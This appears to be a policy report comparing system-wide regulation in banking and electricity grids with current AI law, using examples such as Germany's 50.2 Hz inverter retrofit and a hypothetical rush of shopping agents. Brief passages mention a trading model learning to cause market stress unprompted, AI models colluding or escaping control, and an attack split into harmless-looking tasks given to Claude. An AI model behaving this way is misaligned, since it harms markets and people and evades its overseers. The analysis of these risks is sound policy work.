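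Critics of designation say regulators should focus on activities. If several firms take the same risk, burdening only one gives its rivals an advantage and may move the risk elsewhere. Many small firms that act alike can also do as much damage as one very large firm. Brunnermeier and colleagues call such firms "systemic in a herd", and regulators who looked only for large, dangerous firms would miss them.

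Defenders of designation can point to AIG, which lost money on credit default swaps and securities lending at the same time. Regulators who each watched one activity could have missed the combination. The council's power over activities is also weak, because other agencies can ignore its recommendations. Kress and Zhang quote a description of the council in this role as a "glorified think tank". When it recommended stricter rules for money market funds, the SEC resisted and adopted considerably milder ones.

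American policy has changed with the party in power. In 2019 the council said it would look at activities first and designate a firm only after weighing the costs and the likelihood of distress. It dropped those conditions in 2023 but had designated no new firms by the time the administration changed in January 2025. In December 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the council, announced that the council would pay more attention to economic growth and to removing burdensome rules.

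Regulating activities and supervising firms fail in different circumstances, so there is little reason to choose only one. But regulating activities cannot replace supervising firms if the regulator's only power over activities is to write letters to other agencies.

### How much of this regulates the system?

Officials often describe the rules made since 2008 as macroprudential. Kress and Zhang, two law professors who used to work at the Federal Reserve, call this a myth. They accept that the reforms made finance safer but argue that most are "supersized versions" of the old rules for individual banks.

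Their best example is the American stress test. The Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession and calculates what each bank would lose. It doesn't calculate what happens when the banks respond by selling assets or refusing to lend to one another. In the fire-sale example, the test would include the first loss of 1 but not the 19 that every bank then sells. In 2022, 12 of the 23 banks tested received the minimum extra requirement of 2.5%, the same as smaller banks that took no test. Research also suggests that the tested banks have become more alike, because they buy the assets that do well in the Federal Reserve's models.

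Kress and Zhang find weaknesses in the more ambitious tools too. The Federal Reserve has had a countercyclical buffer since 2013 but, when they wrote, had never raised it above zero, despite one of the longest economic expansions on record. Raising it would annoy banks and borrowers immediately, while the benefit would come years later and might go unnoticed. The Federal Reserve based the surcharge on the assumption that a bank with twice the systemic importance would do twice the damage if it failed, although it admitted that the true figure was probably higher. Only counterparty limits and central clearing meet Kress and Zhang's full definition of macroprudential rules.

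In March 2020, some of the rules for individual banks worsened a rush to sell US government bonds. Large banks normally buy these bonds when there are too many sellers, but one rule required them to hold equity against all assets, however safe, and they feared that buying more would push them below the minimum. Another rule required them to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals. Officials urged banks to draw on these assets, but the average bank in one sample increased its surplus over the requirement by about ten percentage points. The Federal Reserve had to buy enormous quantities of bonds itself.

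The collapse of Archegos in 2021 is closer to the fire-sale example. Archegos, which managed one family's money, used contracts with several banks to bet on the same few shares. The banks protected themselves by buying those shares, and each looked adequately protected on its own. When Archegos ran out of cash, many of the banks sold their shares, prices fell further, and together the banks lost more than $10 billion. None of them knew how much Archegos had borrowed from the others.

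Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, relied on uninsured deposits, as did other regional banks. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. When they did, depositors at similar banks did the same. A supervisor who compared the banks' funding could have seen this shared weakness in advance, though Silicon Valley Bank also had large losses on its bonds, which ordinary supervision should have caught.

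Crockett's speech contains a good reply to Kress and Zhang. He distinguished the two kinds of policy by their aims, not their instruments, since supervisors' tools necessarily act on individual institutions. If a regulator makes a bank hold more equity because its failure would hurt others, the rule serves the system even though it looks like an old one. In the example, a bank with equity of 7 can absorb the first loss without selling, and nobody needs to model what the other banks would do. This is a good defense of the surcharge but a weaker one of the stress test, which leaves out the reactions that turn a loss into a crisis.

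Another reply is that the alternative is difficult. Brunnermeier and colleagues wrote in 2009 that attempts to include banks' reactions in stress tests had not yet "borne much fruit". The Bank of England has since shown one way to do it. In an exercise that ended in 2024, it gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses the same imagined market shock and asked what each would do. It then combined the answers and asked again. Some funds had counted on borrowing from banks that said they would refuse to lend. No test of a single firm could have found this, because each firm's plan seemed reasonable on its own.

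There is also evidence that buffers work when banks can use them. From 2000, Spain made its banks build up reserves in good times. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues found that in the crisis, one extra percentage point of buffer was associated with 9 percentage points more credit to a firm and 6 points more employment. Spain still needed a European rescue for its banks in 2012, so the reserves softened the crash but were far too small to prevent it. The overall record since 2008 is harder to judge because, although large banks came through the pandemic with much more equity than before, governments and central banks were supporting the whole economy at the time.

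On balance, Kress and Zhang are right about the stress tests and the unused American buffer. Their label matters less than they suggest, because more equity for each bank also makes fire sales less likely. But more equity cannot reveal that five banks depend on the same client.

### The same AI model in many firms

Financial authorities now worry that AI could make firms behave more alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the stability of the British financial system, discussed this in April 2025. If many banks use models with the same flaw, they may all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply to the same borrowers. Trading programs built on similar models or data may take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. The committee also considered the danger that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it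 without its owner's instruction.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, has concentrated on suppliers. It warned in 2024 that finance could come to depend on a few providers of AI models, chips and cloud computing. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this dependence and lacked good data. Supervisors need to know which firms rely on the same model as well as how many use AI, but a bank may not know what model runs inside software it buys.

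Some regulators can now supervise the suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical to finance, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Britain has a similar power, and in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to use it for major AI and cloud providers. The committee also called for stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock. These powers extend designation to firms because others depend on their services, rather than because they owe others money.

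The mechanisms behind these warnings are well known from earlier crises, but there is still little evidence of how strong they are with AI. In 2010, traders' programs sold at the same time without sharing a language model. Firms that use the same model may also give it different data and instructions, which could make them less alike than their shared supplier suggests.

### What carries over to AI

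The most useful lesson is that rules can do harm by making everyone react in the same way at once. Like the bank that sells 19 to restore its ratio, a robotaxi that stops when it is unsure is acting prudently, but either response is harmful when hundreds do it together. Before requiring every AI agent to halt, hand over to a human or switch to a backup in some situation, a regulator should ask what would happen if all of them did it in the same minute.

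Finance also shows that effective rules push business elsewhere, which Brunnermeier and colleagues call the boundary problem. If a rule restrains banks, borrowers and lenders have a reason to deal through firms it doesn't cover. AI developers and users could respond similarly, by moving to another country or to models that anyone can download and run. A regulator might then see fewer dangerous agents among the firms it supervises even though the total hasn't fallen.

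Discretion is unreliable too, as the American buffer shows. An official who can tighten a rule in good times will face pressure not to from everyone who is benefiting. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore want the buffer to rise by formula when credit grows too fast. A similar rule for AI could require a marketplace to hold more spare capacity as the number of agents on it grows. But regulators can base a formula for banks on a century of data about credit booms, and nobody has comparable data on agents.

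Many of the tools of bank regulation would be harder to copy for AI agents. A bank has a balance sheet, so a regulator can express a good part of its strength in a single ratio and compare it with other banks. A shopping agent has no equivalent measure, since its capacity for harm depends on what it can do and what it interacts with. Banks also need a licence, and a supervisor can inspect their books and close them if necessary. Even with these powers, regulators did not foresee the collapse of Archegos. They would know far less about a population of agents that anyone can add to without registering.

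Trading halts work because buyers and sellers meet on exchanges that can suspend trading. An online marketplace could likewise halt the agents that trade on it, but nobody could halt agents that deal directly with one another across the open internet.

The biggest difference is the lender of last resort, the central bank that lends to banks when nobody else will. Hockett (2015) explains in *The Macroprudential Turn* that a bank can fail because of a false rumour. A bank that has lent out most of its deposits cannot pay everyone at once, so each depositor is right to withdraw their money if they expect the others to. A central bank can end such a run because it can create as much money as the bank needs to borrow. But banks may take more risks if they expect to be rescued.

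No authority can create a working AI model on the day a widely used one fails. Firms would need to keep a replacement from a different supplier ready and test it often enough to know that it works. They would have to pay for it even in years when they didn't need it, and banks object to holding more equity for the same reason.

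## How do electricity grids combine rules for devices with rules for the whole?

Grid operators pay power stations every day to stand by in case another fails, so electricity customers already fund the kind of backup that banks resist paying for. Operators also depend on rules for individual devices, such as required settings for solar inverters. Some of the most serious recent disturbances happened because protective settings triggered the same response in thousands of devices at the same moment.

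### What a grid must do every second

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. If customers use more than power stations produce, the extra energy comes from the motion of the spinning generators, which slow down. This lowers the frequency of the current, which is normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If power stations produce too much, the frequency rises. Frequency is nearly the same across a whole connected grid, so a device in Portugal can detect a mismatch between supply and demand as far away as Poland.

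After a sudden loss of power P, the frequency initially falls at a rate of f × P / (2E), where f is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a 50 Hz grid stores 1,500 gigawatt-seconds. Losing 3 gigawatts (GW) lowers the frequency by 50 × 3 / 3,000 = 0.05 Hz per second, and losing 9 GW lowers it by 0.15 Hz per second. European grids start cutting off customers automatically at about 49 Hz. If nothing else responded, the frequency would reach that level 20 seconds after the smaller loss and less than 7 seconds after the larger one.

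Operators prepare for such losses with the N-1 rule. If a grid has N major elements, such as generators, lines and transformers, it must keep working after the loss of any one of them. Suppose two identical lines supply a city and each can carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). An inspector who tested them separately would approve 2,000 MW in total. Under the N-1 rule the limit is 1,000 MW, because either line may have to carry everything alone. After a loss, the operator must adjust the grid so that it could survive another one. In North America, the deadline for this is usually 30 minutes.

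| When it acts | What protects the grid | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| First seconds after a fault | Spinning machines and the automatic settings of devices | Interface rules |
| Seconds to minutes | Reserve power stations and batteries, which respond automatically | System rule on the size of the reserve |
| Minutes to hours | Orders from the control room | Duty to obey the system operator |
| Years beforehand | Simulations of the loss of each major element | Planning standards |

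### How voluntary standards became law

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout began in Ohio, where three high-voltage lines, none of them overloaded, sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. An alarm program in the control room had also failed, so FirstEnergy's operators did not realise that their grid could no longer survive another loss. The power moved to other lines and overloaded them. Protective equipment on a fourth major line then reacted to the heavy flow as if it were a short circuit and disconnected the line, and within about eight minutes the blackout had spread to New York and Ontario.

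FirstEnergy had broken several rules of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which the industry had founded in 1968 after an earlier blackout. But those rules were voluntary, and NERC could not fine anyone. The American and Canadian investigators' first recommendation was to make reliability standards compulsory. Congress adopted the idea in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first compulsory standards took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the 2003 blackout.

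By law, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC doesn't write standards itself, but it can order NERC to write one on a particular subject by a deadline, as FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains. Once FERC approves a standard, either body can enforce it. The 2005 Act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

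System operators such as PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, run the grid, not FERC or NERC. If a line is about to overload, PJM can order a power station to reduce its output or a utility to cut off customers, and they must comply unless doing so would be unsafe or illegal. State regulators are responsible for the local wires that reach homes, so a rooftop solar panel and a large solar farm can fall under different authorities.

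### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts to the grid's alternating current. Until 2011, German solar systems were set to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was sensible for a small number of panels. High frequency means too much power, and a panel that disconnects in abnormal conditions can't energise a line that repair crews believe is dead. An inspector could easily test whether an inverter disconnected at the right frequency.

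Germany had about 2 GW of solar panels in 2005 and about 25 GW by the end of 2011. In a study, the consulting firm Ecofys calculated what would happen if the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz on a sunny day. About 9 GW would disconnect at once, equivalent to 9 to 13 large power stations, according to *Grid-related ancillary services* by the German economics ministry (BMWi). The reserve for all of continental Europe could replace only 3 GW. The frequency had already passed 50.2 Hz in November 2006, when the European grid split into three parts and the frequency in the north-east rose to about 51.4 Hz.

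The N-1 rule offered no protection, because engineers had sized the reserve for the loss of very large power stations. A 30-kilowatt solar system is too small to appear in that calculation. But 300,000 such systems with the same setting add up to 9 GW, and if they all shut off together at 50.2 Hz, the grid loses three times as much power as the reserve can replace. The shared setting created a risk of common-cause failure even if every inverter worked as designed.

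The study recommended changing all systems above 10 kilowatts that had started operating after 1 September 2005, NS Energy reports. That meant about 315,000 systems, according to *Retrofitting of PV systems to solve 50.2 Hz problem planned* (2011). For each one, an installer usually only had to update the software or change a setting. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from FNN, a German forum on network technology, estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system, excluding some costs such as the grid companies' own administration.

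A 2012 German government ordinance required local grid companies to organise and pay for the changes to solar installations, and required owners to cooperate. By August 2014, about 200,000 systems had new settings. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) attributes delays to the number of parties involved, including grid companies, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers.

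Engineers then found the same problem at low frequencies. If the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, wind farms, biomass plants and other small generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would disconnect when the grid was already short of power. In December 2014 the German cabinet adopted a second round of changes, covering about 21,000 plants.

### Turning a study into a setting

To replace the 50.2 Hz rule, German engineers had to decide how hundreds of thousands of inverters should behave together, then write an instruction that each inverter could follow alone. They used two solutions.

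The first is gradual reduction. Above 50.2 Hz, an inverter lowers its output by 40% for each additional hertz. At 50.5 Hz, systems producing 9 GW would together cut their output by 12%, or about 1.1 GW. They increase their output again as the frequency falls, which keeps the correction from overshooting.

The second solution suits older inverters that can only switch on or off. The engineers give them different disconnection thresholds, spread between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz. If the spread is even, a sixth of the inverters have disconnected by the time the frequency reaches 50.5 Hz, which removes 1.5 of the 9 GW. Each inverter still disconnects abruptly, but their total output falls gradually as the frequency rises. The safety of the grid here depends on making the inverters behave differently from one another, although a product standard normally makes products behave alike.

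Either setting becomes unsafe if enough inverters use it. With evenly spread thresholds, a sudden rise of 0.1 Hz removes one-twelfth of the output. That is 0.75 GW when the total is 9 GW, but with 36 GW of such systems the loss would be 3 GW, equal to the whole reserve. Engineers can test an individual inverter to check that it has the right threshold, but they have to study the grid to find out how many inverters can safely share that threshold, and repeat the study as the number of devices grows.

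Gradual reduction has been compulsory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018. It has already helped stabilise the frequency in real incidents, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*. DNV, which certifies such equipment, concludes in *The German 50.2 Hz problem* that the system must be tested as well as its components.

These settings work because every device can measure the grid's frequency, which shows whether supply and demand are balanced across the whole grid. A shopping agent cannot detect how many other agents are about to visit the same website.

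### Solar farms that misread the grid

American engineers found a related problem at large solar farms. On 16 August 2016, smoke and flames from the Blue Cut Fire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. Protective equipment cleared each one within a fraction of a second, as it should, but after one of them, solar farms stopped supplying about 1,200 MW.

More than half of that loss came from a measurement error. The short circuit briefly distorted the wave of the alternating current, which led some inverters to calculate that the frequency had fallen below 57 Hz. They disconnected at once as a protective measure. The true frequency never fell below 59.8 Hz. A test with a clean artificial wave would not have revealed the fault, because the inverters responded correctly to the frequency they had calculated.

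The fix was to make inverters wait before acting on such a reading. NERC found that a similar fire in October 2017 caused no more disconnections from this error, but about 900 MW of solar power still dropped out for other reasons, including brief changes in voltage. In May 2021, a fault at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, Texas, led to the loss of about 1,100 MW of solar power. Another fault in the same area in June 2022 removed about 1,700 MW of solar power and more than 800 MW from conventional plants, which together came close to the largest loss that the Texas grid was designed to withstand.

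The remedy in each case is a ride-through requirement, an interface rule that a device must stay connected and keep supplying power during a disturbance of a given depth and length. NERC at first relied on alerts and voluntary guidance. In October 2023, FERC's Order No. 901 required it to write mandatory standards for solar farms, wind farms and batteries. These standards cover how the equipment behaves, what data owners must share and what studies grid planners must carry out.

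FERC approved the ride-through standard on 24 July 2025, almost nine years after the Blue Cut Fire. A year later, the industry had voted for a revised version, with 88% in favour, according to a summary from New York's reliability council, NYSRC (2026). Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, reported in August 2026 that FERC had approved another group of standards in February and that work on the last group was continuing.

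### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel chaired by experts from two operators unaffected by the blackout. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including swings in power and voltage, weak voltage control, and generators that disconnected in quick succession.

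Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place. Generators can raise or lower it nearby by supplying or absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work. If a generator that is holding the voltage down disconnects, the voltage rises. That can push neighbouring generators past their safety limits, and when they disconnect, the voltage rises further. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, that blackout was the first in continental Europe to involve such a cascade.

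The disconnections protected the equipment, much as a bank's sale of assets protects the bank. Even small solar systems contributed. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that, according to manufacturers' data, many of these systems' inverters had disconnected because of high voltage. This can happen while the voltage on the main transmission grid is still within limits, so a control room that monitors only the large lines may not see the problem until the small systems have disconnected.

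A gap in Spain's device rules made voltage harder to control. Most solar and wind farms had to keep their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not adjust it when the voltage rose. A farm could follow this rule and still not help control the voltage. Spain's regulator approved a change in June 2025 that lets these farms control voltage actively.

The panel's findings support the criticism that grid rules had not made enough use of what modern inverters can do. This is narrower than blaming the blackout on renewable energy, though people who do so can point out that solar output was high at the time. Most of the recommendations are for grid operators to carry out, and the technology for them already exists, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

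### Data centres that leave together

Large consumers can unbalance a grid as badly as generators can. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia, an area full of data centres. Equipment at each end of the line switched it back on three times to test whether the fault had cleared, which is normal practice because most faults are brief. The first attempts from the two ends coincided, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, including the original fault. Each short circuit lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

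A data centre switches to batteries during such a dip and normally returns to the grid straight afterwards. But many in the area also had a program that moved them to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept them there until somebody reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and demand immediately fell by about 1,260 MW. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, and NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that most of it lasted for hours.

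The line's equipment and the data centres' programs all worked as intended, but the equipment's timing combined with the programs' counting rule to cause the trouble. If each pair of attempts had come more than a minute after the previous pair, no minute would have contained three dips. The data centres could also have used a higher count, or different counts from one another. Nobody had compared the two designs, and NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted losses of this kind.

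The grid coped easily in 2024. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage back to normal by switching off some equipment. A similar event followed in February 2025. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a single line fault in Virginia led data centres to drop about 3,800 MW. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes it as the largest such event PJM has experienced. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and NERC allows 30.

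Each data centre has good reason to disconnect from the grid when the power looks unreliable, just as each Waymo car had a reason to wait for confirmation during San Francisco's power cut. PJM could order power stations to produce less once demand had fallen, but it could not have stopped the data centres from disconnecting. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) notes that such losses happen within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond. The system operator therefore needs an interface rule built into the equipment before a fault occurs.

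### What data centres had to do by late 2026

NERC's compulsory standards had traditionally covered the companies that produce and transmit power, not ordinary customers. In May 2026 it issued an alert at its highest level for only the third time, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert listed seven "essential actions" for grid companies, but these had no penalties attached. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that companies had to answer 33 questions about the actions but did not have to carry them out.

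On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of compulsory standards by the end of the year. *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026), by Meier of the Texas grid operator ERCOT, summarises the August drafts. Owners of large data centres would have to tell planners when their equipment disconnects and how it recovers, and show that these details match the settings in use. They would also have to install recorders that capture what happens during a fault, and obey the system operator's instructions, which would bring them under the same kind of authority as power stations.

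NERC left a ride-through requirement out of the drafts and deferred it to a second phase, with a workplan due by March 2027. Its working group has recommended one voltage rule for the whole country, based on the Texas rule, but a separate frequency rule for each of the large connected grids. Separate frequency rules make sense because the same loss of demand changes the frequency more on a small grid than on a large one.

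The first standards passed the industry's final vote in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals on data centres (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Texas is ahead of the national process. The first data centres built to its ride-through standard were about to start operating in November (Cooper, 2026, *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*). Cooper cites them as proof that firm rules need not slow construction, but he runs a company that sells power equipment and would gain from such rules.

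Size limits could weaken the new standards. NERC first proposed to cover sites from 20 MW and later raised the minimum to 50 MW. Bauer (2025) reported in *Data Center Event* that about 60 separate connections dropped between 2 MW and 85 MW each in the 2024 event, an average of 25 MW. A site can have several connections, so this average doesn't mean that most sites would be exempt. But many sites below the minimum could still disconnect at the same time, as Germany's small solar systems might have done.

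### The price of this method

Engineers from the regulated companies help draft NERC's standards, and the industry must approve them by a two-thirds majority. An early version of the ride-through standard for solar and wind farms failed to get enough votes. In August 2024 NERC's board used special powers to speed up the process, and a revised version passed that autumn. Involving the companies makes sense because they know how their equipment behaves and a regulator may not. In the Virginia event, for example, NERC learned about the counting programs by talking to the data centres' owners. But companies that vote on their own duties have a reason to prefer weak or late ones.

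NERC proposed an overhaul of its procedures in August 2026. Faster rules would have helped in Virginia, where the third event was two and a half times as large as the first. But a regulator who rushed to impose a rule like Germany's old 50.2 Hz setting, which was clear, easy to test and widely adopted, on every data centre could cause another simultaneous disconnection.

Grid rules often follow failures, but the 50.2 Hz problem is an encouraging exception because Ecofys found it by calculation before it had caused a blackout. Ecofys needed fairly simple information: how many systems existed, how much they could produce and at what frequency they would disconnect. Planners could not do the same for Virginia's data centres while they did not know how the backup systems were set.

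A problem can be expensive to fix once the devices are in use, even if it is discovered early. Changing the threshold after installation took tens of millions of euros and visits to hundreds of thousands of buildings, though setting a different one in the factory would have cost almost nothing. NERC's working group faces the same problem with existing data centres and is considering different requirements and dates for them.

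Remote control would make such repairs cheaper, but it can introduce another shared weakness, because someone who can correct 300,000 inverters with one command could also switch them all off. Clean Energy Wire reports a warning from Germany's information security office that a recent solar law could expose the power supply to interference from China, where many inverters are made.

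## What do today's AI laws regulate?

Most AI law regulates a product, a developer or a particular use, and rules about what many products do together are rare. AI law has very little like an electricity grid's operator, which can give orders to every power station, or the grid's compulsory rules for much of the equipment that connects to it.

To compare the laws, suppose twenty firms sell shopping agents, and every agent complies with every rule that applies to it. When a factory that makes infant formula closes, all the agents order a month's supply for their users within the same hour. Shops across the region run out, and parents who don't use an agent can't find formula for a week.

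| Law | What it acts on | Status in December 2026 | Would it apply to the shortage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | A product and its intended use | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | A model and its provider | In force | Probably not |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms | In force | Yes, if the agents bought on such a platform |
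| Singapore's framework for agents | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary | Only as advice |
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Developers of the most advanced models | Enacted | No |
| State laws on uses, such as Colorado's | Decisions about individuals | Varies by state | No |
| California's AB 325 | Pricing algorithms that competitors share | In force | No, but it could apply to a price rise |
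| FRONTIER Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Bill in the US House | No |

### The EU AI Act and the single product

The EU AI Act follows the pattern of European product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" products. Some are high-risk because EU law already regulates them, or the products they help keep safe, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because they are intended for use in one of eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice.

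The provider, usually the firm that develops the product and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and ensure that the product is accurate and robust. In most of the eight areas, the provider checks its own compliance. Authorities can later inspect the provider's premises, order a recall and impose fines.

The duties for the eight areas now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027 respectively, but the EU's governments gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

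A shopping agent falls into neither group, so the high-risk rules would not apply to the formula shortage even after those dates. Hiring software is on the list, so it is a fairer test. Twenty employers could use hiring products that meet every requirement and still all reject the same applicant because the products misread the same line of a CV.

The EU AI Act has rules on how AI products interact with other systems, but they apply to one product at a time. Article 15 requires a high-risk product to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their products after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. In hiring, Article 15 protects a product from errors caused by its surroundings, but it doesn't protect an applicant from the combined effect of twenty hiring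 products. Article 72 comes closer to addressing that effect, but each provider sees only its own customers' rejections.

### A threshold for the most capable models

Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models to the EU AI Act late in the negotiations. The Act classifies a model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

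A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It tells providers to consider, among other tendencies, collusion and conflict with other AI models. A provider can test for these in its laboratory, using copies of its own model and rivals' models already on sale. But the shopping agents in the example neither colluded nor used any unusual capability, so even a thorough provider might find nothing to report.

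Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the whole Act for regulating "discrete technical artifacts", when the risk from an agent depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings. Suppose a firm sells an agent that compares prices and later gives it access to users' bank accounts. The agent can now do much more damage, but its model hasn't changed and its intended use is still shopping, so the firm's duties under the Act stay roughly the same. Makers of the tools agents use, such as payment services, often fall outside the Act because they provide neither a model nor an AI system.

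The criticism is slightly too strong when a product's intended use changes. If a firm turns a general chatbot into hiring software, the Act treats that firm as the provider of a new high-risk product, though merely giving the chatbot access to a bank account does not have this effect.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that when agents from several firms interact, regulators need information about the whole ecosystem that no single firm can obtain. They suggest that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, could begin by pooling the information firms must already submit under the Act. In late 2025, the office had about 125 staff in six units, only some of which enforce the Act. It paid senior technical staff the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while the British government's AI Security Institute paid $126,000 to $175,000.

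### Twenty causes and no report

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk product to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply the article.

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes each incident has one cause and happens at one moment. They cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split the work into tasks that looked harmless and had Claude carry them out. The damage came from the tasks combined, so it is unclear whether the attack would have been reportable under the draft.

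Reporting duties can also miss harm with many causes. A provider has to report once it has found a causal link between its product and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Suppose the duty covered shopping agents, and each of the twenty firms' agents had placed 5% of the formula orders. Each firm could correctly conclude that the shops would have run out even without its agent, because the other 95% of the orders were enough to empty the shelves. The regulator would then receive no reports about a shortage that the twenty agents had caused together.

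The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a product leads to "directly or indirectly". The Commission could therefore improve the rule by covering joint causes in its guidelines, without asking lawmakers to amend the Act. The delay to the high-risk rules gives it more time. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents. In the example, a pharmacist with empty shelves would probably notice the problem before any developer.

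### What other European laws add

The AI Act largely leaves out the kind of systemic risk that worries financial regulators. Its high-risk list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life or health insurance, but not trading software. Twenty trading agents could therefore start a fire sale even though the Act classifies none of them as high-risk.

Older financial law fills much of this gap. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that keep their programs from contributing to a disorderly market. It also requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a sharp price move. A halt works whether or not each program complied with its own rules, so this part of European law covers the system the programs form together.

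The Digital Services Act (DSA) does something similar for online platforms. Every year, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks from its design and use, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include harm to public health and children, and the platform must consider whether "automated exploitation" of its service contributes to them. A very large marketplace would therefore have good reason to prepare for a rush by shopping agents, for example by limiting how much baby formula each customer can buy.

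During a serious threat to public health or security, the Commission can also require very large platforms to act, but only after a board of national regulators recommends it. That process is far too slow for a rush that lasts an hour. And if the agents bought directly from the websites of 500 small shops, no platform would be large enough for these duties to apply.

The AI Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk product. They must monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An employer could therefore stop using faulty hiring software without waiting for the provider. This helps once somebody has noticed a problem, but one employer knows no more than one provider about what happens at the other nineteen.

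European law as a whole covers more collective harm than the AI Act alone, but mainly harm that occurs through a stock exchange or a very large platform.

### Singapore's advice for agents

The EU wrote the AI Act before agents were in wide use. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do.

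The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deploying it, give each agent an identity traceable to a responsible person or department, and require human approval for important or irreversible actions. It also recommends testing agents together as well as separately, because one agent's mistake can spread to others.

This advice answers some of the criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues, because it starts from what an agent can reach, such as a bank account, instead of how much computing power went into its model. It is most useful for a multi-agent system that one organisation controls. A firm that followed it could discover that its thousand shopping agents all react to the same news, and could then spread their orders over a day, but it could not do this for the agents of the other nineteen firms.

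### American laws on developers and on uses

American states have passed two main kinds of AI law. One kind regulates frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, at the company level. California's law of this kind, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

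California defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must have helped somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Buying baby formula for a customer is none of these, so the definition would not cover it even if many babies went hungry as a result. The definition suits the law's purpose of preventing disasters that an individual model could cause. The law also leaves out smaller developers, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider a weakness because those developers' agents may be highly capable too.

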